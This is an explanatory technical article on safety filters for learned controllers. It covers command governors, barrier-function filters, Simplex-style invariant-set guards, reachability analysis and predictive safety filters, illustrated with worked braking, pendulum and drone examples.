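# Safety layers for learned controllers: command governors, barrier-function filters and invariant-set guards

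## Safe sets and the job of a safety layer

A safety layer, or safety filter, sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It passes on a proposed command if the command is safe and otherwise issues a different one. Engineers have used safety layers with human pilots and conventional controllers, and now also use them with learned controllers, meaning control laws obtained at least partly from data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) may fly a drone very well without any proof that it will respect a physical limit, so the safety layer is added to supply that proof.

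Engineers can build a safety layer in several ways. A command governor changes the target sent to a control loop that is already stable. A barrier-function filter makes the smallest change to the control input that keeps the machine safe. An invariant-set guard lets the learned controller run until the machine reaches the edge of a safe region, then switches to a trusted backup controller. All of them depend on a safe set, which takes some care to define.

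### The control loop

At each instant, sensors measure the state of the machine, written x: the numbers that describe its present condition, such as position and speed. The controller turns the state, and often a target as well, into an input u, such as a motor torque or a braking force. The machine responds, the state changes, and the cycle starts again. Anything else that pushes on the machine, such as wind, counts as a disturbance d. A model is an equation that predicts the response:

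ẋ = f(x, u, d)

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the equation in discrete time steps, with the next state as a function of the present one, which suits a computer that acts at fixed intervals. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, also include the model's errors in d, so a bound on d is partly a claim about how wrong the model can be.

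Constraints are limits on the state and the input. For example, a vehicle must not touch an obstacle, and a motor cannot exceed its maximum torque. The constraint set contains all states and inputs that are within these limits at the current instant.

### What a learned controller lacks

An engineer can write down a classical controller's control law and analyse it together with the model. This is much harder when the control law is a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data. Hess and colleagues point out that the data rarely cover dangerous edge cases, and that operating conditions drift away from those the data do cover. Testing doesn't make up for these limits. They cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of testing to show a commonly required level of safety. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the guarantees that come with each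 family of learning methods, and they list "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the machine.

A learned controller can perform well without a proof that it is safe. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) tests a learned controller on a thruster fault absent from its training, with the thrust and moment coefficients multiplied by 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1. The controller still recovered from considerable pushes, though from a much smaller region than with healthy thrusters. A model-based controller with no information about the fault failed in almost every push test, although a version that estimated the fault online would probably have done much better. The learned controller was the more robust of the two, but its limits were found by testing, and no theorem would have provided them in advance.

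One response is to verify the network directly. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, mention notable efforts of this kind but judge that such controllers are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. With a safety layer, engineers verify a smaller component instead. The safety argument for the layer does not depend on the learned controller's internals, so engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the layer should increase confidence in a controller that already deserves some, not substitute for that confidence.

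### Why obeying the limit now is not enough

It is not enough for a safety layer to block the next command if it breaks a limit, and a braking example from Hess and colleagues shows why. A vehicle moves at 6 m/s in a straight line toward an obstacle 8 m away, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to 5 m/s². The only limit on its position is that it must not hit the obstacle.

Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/(2a). At 6 m/s this is 36/10 = 3.6 m, which leaves the vehicle 4.4 m to spare. Now suppose the controller never brakes. Hess and colleagues use this case to represent a learned controller that fails to react to the obstacle.

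| Time | Distance to obstacle | Distance needed to stop | To spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.0 m | 3.6 m | 4.4 m |
| 0.50 s | 5.0 m | 3.6 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.73 s | 3.6 m | 3.6 m | 0 m |
| 1.00 s | 2.0 m | 3.6 m | −1.6 m |
| 1.33 s | 0 m | 3.6 m | collision |

Between 0.73 s and 1.33 s the vehicle breaks no limit, but it can no longer avoid the collision. If it began braking fully at 1 s, it would still collide at 4 m/s. A layer that checked only for contact would not detect the problem until it was too late to help.

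What the layer has to protect is the set of states from which the vehicle can still stop:

distance ≥ v²/(2 × 5)

Hess and colleagues call the remaining states of the constraint set, where the vehicle is too close to the obstacle for its speed, potential collision states. The formula applies to a vehicle approaching the obstacle. Any distance is safe if the vehicle is standing still or moving away, so Hobbs and colleagues write their version of the example with two cases.

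A permitted state can also be unsafe even at rest, if the actuator is too weak. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the example of an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod that must stay within 0.3 radians of upright. The motor at its base can supply at most 3 N·m. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the torque pulling the pendulum over at angle θ is 20 sin θ, so the motor can hold it only up to about 0.15 radians. If the pendulum is released at rest at 0.2 radians, it starts within the limit but will fall past it whatever the motor does.

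### Invariant sets and Nagumo's condition

A set of states is invariant under a given controller if a system that starts inside it never leaves. It is control invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed input keeps the system inside. A safe set is a control invariant set within the constraint set. Where disturbances matter, the set must be robustly invariant, meaning that the system stays inside under every disturbance within the assumed bound.

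Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller. In the braking example, the set "distance at least v²/10" is invariant under full braking but not under coasting. It is control invariant because at least one controller, full braking, keeps the vehicle inside it. Many smaller safe sets also exist, such as the states in which the vehicle is stopped short of the obstacle, but a layer that enforced that set would never let the vehicle move. A larger safe set means the layer has to intervene less often, so designers want the largest one. In the braking example, that is the set given above. For nonlinear machines with input limits and disturbances, the largest safe set is hard to compute, and Hess and colleagues treat this as a central problem of the field.

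The definition of invariance refers to the whole future, which nobody can check directly. Nagumo's theorem reduces the question to a check at the edge of the set. Let h be a barrier function, a function of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and let f(x) now stand for the motion of the system with its controller in place. The set is invariant if and only if

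ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0

The condition requires that the motion not carry the state outward at any point on the edge. The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest, which at the edge is straight into the set, so its product with f(x) is negative when the motion has an outward part.

For the vehicle, a natural choice of h is the distance to spare, h = distance − v²/10, in metres. If the vehicle brakes at b m/s², the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate b, so ḣ = v(b/5 − 1). Full braking (b = 5) makes ḣ zero, so a vehicle on the edge of the safe set stays there until it stops. Full braking is the only safe input on the edge, because anything weaker makes ḣ negative and the vehicle leaves the set. At 6 m/s, for example, coasting gives ḣ = −6 m/s, and braking at 4 m/s², four fifths of the maximum, gives −1.2 m/s.

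For the theorem to hold, Wabersich and colleagues require a smooth h, a set with some interior, equations of motion with a single solution from each starting point, and a gradient that is not zero anywhere on the edge. Without the gradient condition, a system can pass the test and still leave the set. For example, if the state is a single number x, the set is x ≤ 0, and h = −x³, then the gradient is zero at the edge. This makes ḣ zero there for any motion, so even a system that moves steadily to the right and out of the set passes the test. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, note that an influential earlier paper on barrier functions did not state this condition, although its proof relied on it.

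The theorem applies to continuous time, and according to Wabersich and colleagues it has no general counterpart for discrete-time systems. A safety layer running on a computer acts only at intervals. If it acts every 0.05 s, a vehicle moving at 6 m/s travels 0.3 m between checks, which is enough to carry it out of the safe set. The layer therefore has to predict the state one step ahead or keep a buffer inside the boundary.

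Mitio Nagumo presented the result in Osaka on 16 May 1942, in a German paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. His main theorem is stated for a closed set, without h. Its condition is that from each point of the set there are other points of the set, arbitrarily soon afterwards, that lie almost exactly in the direction of motion. At least one solution then stays in the set for a while. When solutions are unique, this amounts to the modern statement. Other mathematicians rediscovered the condition several times, around 1970 and again in the 2000s.

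### What "deterministic" promises

The layers described here are deterministic, so they always make the same decision given the same measured state, proposed command and stored values from earlier steps. Engineers can therefore replay an intervention and work out why it happened.

A safety layer can consistently make the wrong decision if its model is wrong. Suppose the layer is designed for braking at 5 m/s², but the wet road allows only 3 m/s². A vehicle travelling at 6 m/s then needs 6 m to stop. The layer commands full braking only when 3.6 m remain, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s every time. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from it. Hess and colleagues add that designers must also have identified the harmful states correctly and that the measurements must be accurate.

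### Off-nominal events

The wet road is an off-nominal event, meaning a fault, disturbance or surprise outside the conditions of normal operation. Usage varies a little. NASA's software engineering handbook describes off-nominal behaviours as unexpected or unintended things that a system does, caused by, for example, out-of-range data. The US Department of Energy's *Off-Normal Operation* entry covers events and conditions that harm safety, might harm it, or indicate that it is degrading. Below, "off-nominal" refers to the cause, not the machine's response.

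*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), a study that injects faults into a simulated walking robot after training, groups them as actuator, dynamic and environmental. NASA's list of causes adds the problems of data and computing. Together they give a workable set of kinds:

- actuator faults, such as a worn motor or weak brakes
- changes in the machine's dynamics, such as an unexpected load
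- changes in the surroundings, such as a gust or a slippery road
- bad data, such as a sensor reading outside its valid range
- computing faults in hardware, memory or network
- events in an order that nobody planned for

Off-nominal events affect the safety guarantee in different ways. Weak brakes shrink the true safe set, but the layer keeps enforcing the old one. A distance sensor that reads 1 m too long leaves the true safe set unchanged but gives the layer a false position within it. Some events leave the guarantee intact because they fall within the disturbance bound that the designers assumed.

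### Where the three layers act

The command governor acts furthest from the machine. It assumes an inner loop that is already stable and modifies the target before it enters that loop. In *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021) say the target comes from a human operator or a higher-level planner. A learned component can take the planner's place. The barrier-function filter and the invariant-set guard act later, between the learned controller and the actuators. In the braking example, the guard does nothing for 0.73 s and then applies the brakes fully, while the filter starts braking earlier and more gently. Hobbs and colleagues treat governors as an architecture related to run time assurance, their name for safety layers, but not as a form of it, because they define run time assurance as acting on the control input.

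The three also have separate histories. In *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016) trace governors to a 1990 paper by Kapasouris, Athans and Stein on actuators that reach their limits. They date the step-by-step form used on computers to 1994. Barrier functions came from verification. In the 2000s, researchers used barrier certificates to prove that a finished system would never reach an unsafe state, and researchers later turned the proof into a rule for choosing inputs. In 2019, Ames and colleagues listed applications to cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

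The guard's best-known predecessor is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple trusted one. Related systems that back up human pilots have already saved lives. In autumn 2014, F-16 fighters began carrying an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes over when a crash is imminent. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and the aircraft dived. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

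## Invariant-set guards: switching to a backup controller

To use an invariant-set guard, engineers must first prepare a backup controller they trust and a safe set that the machine never leaves under that controller.

### From Simplex to run time assurance

The design began as a way to upgrade control software. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe a system that lets engineers install a new controller while a process is running. If the new controller proves faulty, a trusted one takes over and the process continues. They demonstrated the system on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

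Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, generalises the idea. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while simple decision logic checks that the state stays inside the region that a high-assurance controller can stabilise. If the state is about to leave that region, the high-assurance controller takes over. Sha already gives neural networks as an example of a hard-to-verify technology that could serve as the high-performance controller. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

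Run time assurance is the broader family of methods that grew out of this work. Hobbs and colleagues divide a Simplex-style guard into a monitor, a backup controller and the decision logic that chooses between the two controllers' outputs. A machine can have several guards at once. In a drone, one guard might protect the aircraft's stability while others check the guidance commands, waypoints and task assignments.

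Simplex was meant for software faults. A physical failure is harder to handle because it changes how the machine responds. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original design may no longer work after such a change. The wet road in the previous section is an example.

### The switching rule

In its simplest form, the rule has two cases:

input = backup controller's input, if the state is on the edge of the safe set

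input = learned controller's input, otherwise

Wabersich and colleagues' version also switches when the learned controller proposes an input beyond the actuators' limits. The state stays in the set because it moves continuously, so it would have to cross the edge to leave, and on the edge the backup controller satisfies Nagumo's condition.

A computer cannot watch the edge continuously, so in practice the rule becomes a cycle:

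1. Monitor: measure the state and read the input that the learned controller proposes.
2. Test: predict where the machine will be at the next check if it receives that input, and see whether this state lies in the safe set.
3. Switch: pass the proposed input on if it does, and use the backup controller if it does not.
4. Hold: once the backup controller is active, keep it active for some minimum time.
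5. Hand back: return control to the learned controller when a release condition is met.

The braking example shows why the second step looks ahead. An ideal guard brakes fully at 0.73 s, when the vehicle is coasting at 6 m/s, 3.6 m from the obstacle. The vehicle stops 1.2 s later with no clearance.

Now suppose the guard checks every 50 ms and tests only the present state. At 0.70 s the vehicle has 3.8 m left and passes the test. At the next check it has 3.5 m left, 0.1 m too little to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s despite full braking. If a check instead happens just before the vehicle reaches the edge, the guard acts almost 0.3 m late, with about 3.3 m left, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at √(36 − 33), or about 1.7 m/s.

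A guard that tests the next state avoids this. At 0.70 s it predicts that coasting would leave 3.5 m at the next check, so it brakes immediately and the vehicle stops 0.2 m short of the obstacle.

The prediction must use the input that the learned controller proposes. If the controller proposes accelerating at 5 m/s² instead of coasting, the vehicle will be going 6.25 m/s at the next check and will need 3.9 m to stop, so the guard must reject the input when about 4.2 m remain. A guard without access to the proposed input must use the worst-case input instead. At 6 m/s, it must switch whenever the vehicle has less than 0.61 m to spare, even if the learned controller was about to brake.

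Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, prove the rule with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They treat the learned controller as a black box and assume only that the monitor samples at least once every τ seconds. Their theorem reduces the safety of the whole system to three conditions:

- The system starts in a safe state, from which either the learned controller may run or the backup controller can take over.
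- While the learned controller runs under the monitor, the system stays safe, and whenever the switching test fails, the system is in a state that the backup controller can handle.
- From any such state, the backup controller keeps the system safe.

The second condition is where the sampling delay matters. One of their examples has a drone meeting another aircraft head-on, as might happen to a delivery drone flying between tall buildings. The backup controller moves the drone sideways with acceleration A until the two are a distance D apart laterally, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. Each aircraft flies at up to V, so the gap between them closes at up to 2V. The learned controller may keep control on approach only while

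gap > D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 20 m, A = 2.5 m/s² and V = 10 m/s, the sideways move takes 4 s. If the monitor could check continuously, the guard would have to act when the gap fell to 100 m. With checks every half second, it has to act at 110 m.

### Holding, handing back and chattering

If the guard returns control to the learned controller as soon as the state is back inside the safe set, the learned controller may immediately push the state to the edge again. The guard then switches rapidly between the learned and backup controllers, which is called chattering.

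A small modelling error is enough to cause this in the braking example. Suppose the brakes deliver 5.5 m/s², 10% more than the model assumes. If h is the distance to spare, full braking gives ḣ = 0.1v and coasting gives ḣ = −v, so each millisecond of coasting uses up the distance gained in ten milliseconds of braking. A guard that checks every millisecond and hands back control at the first opportunity would brake for about 10 ms, release for 1 ms and brake again, roughly 90 times a second. The vehicle would still be safe, and its average deceleration would be almost exactly 5 m/s². But Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant.

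In continuous time, the rule can also require infinitely many switches within a finite period, which is called Zeno behaviour. The equations of motion are then no longer guaranteed to have a solution for the resulting input, so the safety proof no longer holds.

A minimum hold, or dwell time, solves the theoretical problem and reduces the practical one. A guard can impose it only on the backup controller, which is safe to hold for any length of time because the set is invariant under it. The learned controller has no such guarantee. With a hold of 0.5 s, the vehicle with the strong brakes would brake for half a second and coast for about 0.05 s before braking again. Wabersich and colleagues used a hold of 0.01 s on their inverted pendulum, and the motor torque still chattered badly near the edge of the set. A long hold avoids the chatter but can leave the learned controller running for little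 of the time.

Another remedy is to make the condition for handing back control stricter than the condition for taking over. A guard might take over when h falls to zero but hand back control only when h has risen above some positive value. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it too. Hobbs and colleagues call a guard latched if it waits for a separate release condition and unlatched if it hands back control as soon as the danger test clears. The release condition might be a fixed time, a particular configuration of the machine or a decision by a human operator. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

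The backup controller must be able to reach the re-entry condition, or the learned controller will never get control back. Suppose the vehicle's guard returns control only when h is at least 1 m. Under full braking at the modelled 5 m/s², h stays at zero until the vehicle stops. With the stronger brakes, it reaches only about 0.33 m. Either way, the vehicle would stand in front of the obstacle indefinitely, and the guard would block even a command to reverse. A better re-entry condition would also return control when the vehicle is at rest and the proposed input does not move it forward.

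Slagel and colleagues add two proof conditions for returning control to the learned controller. First, the switching test must pass whenever the release condition holds, so that the guard never returns control and immediately takes it back. Second, engineers must prove that the backup controller can bring the system to a state where the test passes, which shows that the learned controller can regain control. In the drone example, the release condition is that the drone is more than D past the other aircraft. The two are then moving apart, and both proof conditions hold.

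Engineers can also make the switch gradual by blending the two inputs, giving the backup controller more weight as the state approaches the edge. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) bases the blend on the distance from the edge. The edge argument carries over unchanged only if the backup controller's weight reaches 100% at the edge, and a sampled system still needs a buffer. Blending also makes the guard somewhat less simple, since the learned controller no longer has full control everywhere inside the set.

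### Computing the largest safe set

Everything so far assumes that engineers already have a safe set. For the vehicle, the set follows from the stopping-distance formula. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers have to compute the set, usually before the machine runs.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the largest one. Let ℓ(x) measure how far the state is inside the limits at this instant, with negative values outside. The method computes a value function:

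V(x) = the largest value, over all allowed inputs, of the smallest ℓ that the machine will encounter from now on

V(x) is the smallest margin to a limit that the machine will ever have, starting from state x, under the best possible inputs. Some sequence of inputs keeps the machine within its limits forever if and only if V(x) ≥ 0, so the states that meet this condition form the largest safe set. The same calculation gives the backup controller, which applies the input that makes V rise fastest or fall slowest.

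V satisfies a differential equation:

min { ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x) · f(x, u) } = 0

Neither term is ever negative, and at each state at least one is zero. The first is zero if the machine is already at its closest to the limit. The second is zero if the closest point is still to come and the best available input can only keep V constant. For the approaching vehicle, ℓ is the distance to the obstacle, and the closest point comes when the vehicle stops, so V = distance − v²/10. This is the h of the previous section. Full braking keeps it constant, so the second term is zero, as the equation requires.

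Hess and colleagues explain that disturbances turn the calculation into a game between two players. One chooses the input to keep the machine safe, and the other chooses the disturbance to make it fail. The resulting set is safe against the worst disturbance within the assumed bound.

For most machines, a computer has to solve the equation numerically on a grid of states. Wabersich and colleagues did this for their pendulum on a grid of 101 × 201 points, which took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. To allow for numerical error, they used only the states where V was at least 0.02. This smaller set is still control invariant, as is every set of the form V(x) ≥ ε with ε ≥ 0. The guard based on it intervened less and chattered noticeably less than one based on a simpler set.

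The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points and a vehicle model with four needs 100 million. A drone model with twelve (position, orientation and their rates of change) would need 10²⁴, far more than any computer can handle. Researchers have tried splitting the system into smaller parts, starting from an earlier solution, adapting the grid and approximating V with a neural network. The neural network partly brings back the original problem, because the safe set then depends on a learned function. According to *Safe operation region estimation and certification*, a work from Delft University of Technology, classical reachability methods cannot formally certify such approximations.

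### Polytopes and ellipsoids

Engineers can avoid the grid by restricting the shape of the set. A polytope is a region with flat faces, such as a polygon in two dimensions. If the model is linear and the limits are flat, engineers can compute a safe polytope by repeatedly removing states. They start with the whole constraint set and remove every state from which no allowed input leads back into the set in one step. They repeat this on the smaller set until a round removes nothing. The remaining set is control invariant, because every state in it has an allowed input that keeps the next state in the set.

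In the braking example with steps of 50 ms, the first round removes states from which the vehicle would hit the obstacle within one step even under full braking. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which it can avoid a collision for k steps. If T = 0.05k is the time covered, the most recent round demands

distance ≥ vT − 2.5T²

For a given T, this is a straight line in v, so each round cuts the set along one more straight edge. The table gives the distance the set requires at 6 m/s.

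| Rounds | Time covered | Required distance at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0 m |
| 6 | 0.3 s | 1.58 m |
| 12 | 0.6 s | 2.70 m |
| 18 | 0.9 s | 3.38 m |
| 24 | 1.2 s | 3.60 m |

If the vehicle's speed limit is 6 m/s, the 25th round removes nothing, so the calculation is finished. The straight edges now closely follow the curve v²/10. Stopping early would be dangerous because after 12 rounds the set still includes a vehicle that is certain to crash, travelling at 6 m/s and 2.7 m from the obstacle.

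Engineers can instead work outward. They start with a small set that they know to be safe, such as the vehicle at rest, and repeatedly add the states from which an allowed input leads into the set. Every intermediate set is safe, so they can stop at any time, and the only loss is a smaller set. With either method, the number of faces can grow quickly with the number of state variables, and for some systems the iteration never ends.

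An ellipsoid takes far fewer numbers to describe. It has the form xᵀPx ≤ γ, where the matrix P sets its shape and the number γ sets its size. For twelve state variables, P contains 78 independent numbers, compared with the 10²⁴ grid points above. Designers can get an ellipsoid from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as a controller brings a system to rest. If xᵀPx always decreases under the backup controller, a system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside.

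Wabersich and colleagues built their simplest pendulum guard this way. They designed a linear controller for the upright position, took P from its Lyapunov function and made γ as large as possible while keeping the controller's torque within the motor's 3 N·m limit. They then checked numerically that the set was also invariant for the nonlinear pendulum. The ellipse extends to about 0.18 radians, short of the 0.3 limit, and covers only about 17% of the permitted combinations of angle and speed. The set is safe, but it is so small that the guard intervenes in many states where the pendulum is in no danger.

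Pordal and colleagues improve on this by computing the ellipsoid and the backup controller together, accounting for bounded disturbances and input limits. They pose this as a convex optimisation problem, which solvers can handle reliably even with many state variables. Thomas, He and Sentis (2018) build one safe region from several Lyapunov functions constructed along the system's possible resting points. This suits a machine that can come to rest in many places, because an ellipsoid around only one of them would be needlessly small.

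### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs to store only a small set, called the terminal set. At every step, it looks for a plan that begins with the proposed input, respects all limits and ends in the terminal set. If it finds one, it passes the input on; otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the input that allows such a plan. The filter works much like the outward calculation for polytopes, except that it checks only the present state, while the machine is running.

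With a plan of N steps, the optimisation problem is:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖² over the planned inputs u₀, …, u_N₋₁

subject to

- x₀ = the measured state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for each step, where f is now the model in discrete time
- xᵢ and uᵢ within their limits at each step
- x_N in the terminal set

Only u₀ appears in the first line, because the filter applies only the first input of the plan. At the next step it measures the state again and makes a new plan. The machine therefore has to be able to reach the terminal set, but it may never enter it.

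Hess and colleagues apply this to the braking example with 30 steps of 50 ms. Their terminal set contains only states in which the vehicle has not passed the obstacle and is at rest or moving away. A guard that stored only this set would never let the vehicle approach the obstacle. But full braking over the 1.5 s plan removes 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 m/s, so the filter can accept any speed up to 7.5 m/s, provided there is enough distance to stop.

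For the vehicle coasting at 6 m/s, the filter behaves almost like the guard with the largest safe set. At 0.70 s, another step of coasting would make it impossible to stop in time, so the filter brakes. It applies about 1.6 m/s² for that step, the least braking that still allows the vehicle to stop in time, and brakes almost fully from then on. The vehicle stops with almost no distance to spare, whereas the sampled guard left 0.2 m.

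The length of the plan also limits the vehicle's speed when there is no danger. At 8 m/s, the vehicle needs 6.4 m and 1.6 s to stop. Even if the obstacle is 100 m away, no plan of 1.5 s ends at rest, so the problem has no solution. The filter therefore has to keep the vehicle at or below 7.5 m/s, even on an empty road. Doubling this limit to 15 m/s would require a 60-step plan and a larger problem to solve each time.

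The safety proof uses each valid plan to construct the next. Suppose the filter has a valid plan and applies its first input. If the model is exact, the machine reaches the plan's second state. The remaining inputs still lead to the terminal set, and because that set is control invariant, one more input can keep the machine there. Adding that input to the end of the remaining ones gives a valid plan of the original length. By induction, if the first problem has a solution, so does every later one.

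The argument fails if a disturbance moves the machine away from the planned state, because the old plan may no longer work from there. Robust versions of the filter tighten the limits along the plan to leave room for disturbances. Wabersich and colleagues also describe a version with soft constraints, which allows violations but penalizes them heavily, so the computer always has some answer. This is useful in an emergency, but it does not guarantee that the machine will return to safety. The computer must also finish each calculation in time.

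A guard can use the last plan that passed its check as a backup. In Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, the high-performance controller must supply a sequence of inputs at every step that leads back to a region where the backup controller is known to work. The guard simulates the sequence and, if it reaches that region, applies the first input and stores the rest. Otherwise, the guard replays the stored sequence and then switches to the backup controller. This method needs no optimisation, but a single failed check permanently removes the learned controller from control.

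Model predictive shielding, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter, instead tests a fixed backup controller by simulating what would happen if it took over at the next step. For the vehicle, it checks whether full braking would still work after one more step of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of terminal sets for machines that cannot simply stop: a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a clear area, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from its neighbours. They caution that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors, so a larger stored set can be worth the effort of computing it.

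Wabersich and colleagues compared stored sets with fresh plans directly on the pendulum. They tested each filter with the same hostile input, full torque in alternating directions for six seconds, followed by an ordinary stabilising controller. They then added up how far each filter's output departed from the requested input. A predictive filter with 20 steps of 0.05 s changed the input less than the guards based on stored sets, and the region it could certify was slightly larger than the one from the Hamilton-Jacobi grid, which included a buffer for numerical error. With only two steps, the predictive filter performed worst of all. The 20-step filter's advantage required several orders of magnitude more computation while the pendulum was running.

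## Barrier-function filters: limiting how fast safety is used up

A barrier-function filter limits how fast the machine can approach the edge of the safe set, whereas an invariant-set guard intervenes only at the edge, where it takes over completely. The filter lets the barrier function h fall, but the permitted rate shrinks along with h, so the machine approaches the edge more slowly as it gets closer.

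### The barrier condition

At every instant, the filter enforces

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The designer chooses α, a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 2 per second, a vehicle with 3 m of margin may lose it at up to 6 m/s, and one with 0.3 m at up to 0.6 m/s. On the edge, h is zero and may not fall, which is Nagumo's condition.

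Earlier work on barrier functions required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, consider this too restrictive because h could never decrease, even far from the edge. In the braking example, braking at b m/s² gives ḣ = v(b/5 − 1), so the requirement would mean full braking at every moment, even 100 m from the obstacle.

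The proof that the looser condition keeps the machine in the set is short. For α(h) = γh, multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

d/dt (e^(γt) h) = e^(γt) (ḣ + γh) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). If h starts at zero or above, it stays there. For any other α, compare h with the solution y of ẏ = −α(y) that starts at the same value. A standard lemma says that h never drops below y. And y cannot become negative, because α is negative below zero and y would be rising there. (For the same reason, a machine that has somehow left the set heads back towards it.)

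### The nearest safe input

Many inputs may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller proposed. For this it helps if the input enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does in many machines:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f is the motion without any input and g describes the effect of the input. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u, which is also linear in u. At each instant the filter solves

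minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to

- ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u ≥ −α(h)
- u within the actuators' limits

A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond. Ames and Xu's group used such programs for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They made the speed target a soft constraint, which the program could relax, and the safe distance a hard one.

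With a single barrier and no active input limits, no solver is necessary. Let a be the vector ∇h·g, which measures how strongly each input raises ḣ, and let

η = ∇h·(f + g u_proposed) + α(h)

This is the amount by which the proposed input satisfies the condition. If η is zero or more, the filter passes the input on. If η is negative, the permitted inputs lie on the far side of a flat boundary, and the shortest way to that boundary is along a. Setting u = u_proposed + λa changes the amount to η + λ‖a‖², which is zero when λ = −η/‖a‖². So

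u = u_proposed + (max(0, −η)/‖a‖²) a

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis from a slightly more general version, in which the designer can weight some inputs more heavily than others. The formula breaks down if a is zero while η is negative. In that state no input affects h immediately, and a sound barrier function must rule it out.

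The correction starts at zero and grows smoothly, so the filter avoids the chattering of a guard. On the inverted pendulum of the earlier sections, Wabersich and colleagues found that the motor torque jumped only when the requested torque jumped. But their safe set was small because they chose the barrier function by hand. It covers about 19% of the permitted combinations of angle and speed, little more than the 17% covered by their simplest guard.

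### Braking before the edge

Hess and colleagues run the filter with α(h) = 2h on the vehicle that coasts towards the obstacle from 8 m at 6 m/s. The condition v(b/5 − 1) ≥ −2h gives the braking that the filter must apply:

b = 5(1 − 2h/v), or zero if this is negative

The filter first acts when h = v/2 = 3 m. The stopping distance is 3.6 m, so the vehicle is then 6.6 m from the obstacle. An ideal guard does not act until the vehicle is 3.6 m away.

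| Time | Distance to obstacle | Speed | To spare (h) | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 s | 6.6 m | 6.0 m/s | 3.0 m | 0 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 5.0 m | 5.7 m/s | 1.8 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 2.5 m | 4.3 m/s | 0.65 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 0.8 m | 2.4 m/s | 0.24 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 0.1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.09 m | 3.1 m/s² |

The filter's braking never exceeds about 4 m/s², whereas the guard's jumps from 0 to 5 m/s² instantly. The guard's vehicle stops after 1.9 s. The filter's vehicle keeps creeping forward at roughly twice the remaining distance per second, so in theory it never arrives.

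A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply. At 6 m/s, it first acts at a distance of 3.6 + 6/γ metres.

| γ | First acts at | Braking 0.2 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 2 | 6.6 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| 10 | 4.2 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| guard | 3.6 m | 5.0 m/s² |

All three filters are safe if the model is right. But with γ = 1, the vehicle would brake at 1.3 m/s² from the start of the example, when it still has 4.4 m to spare. A small γ therefore overrides the learned controller in many states where nothing is wrong.

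A sampled version of the filter requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − c) times its present value, for some c between 0 and 1. If c = 1, the next state only has to lie in the safe set, which is the test a sampled guard uses. With 50 ms steps, γ = 2 corresponds to a c of about 0.1.

### Late-acting inputs and weak actuators

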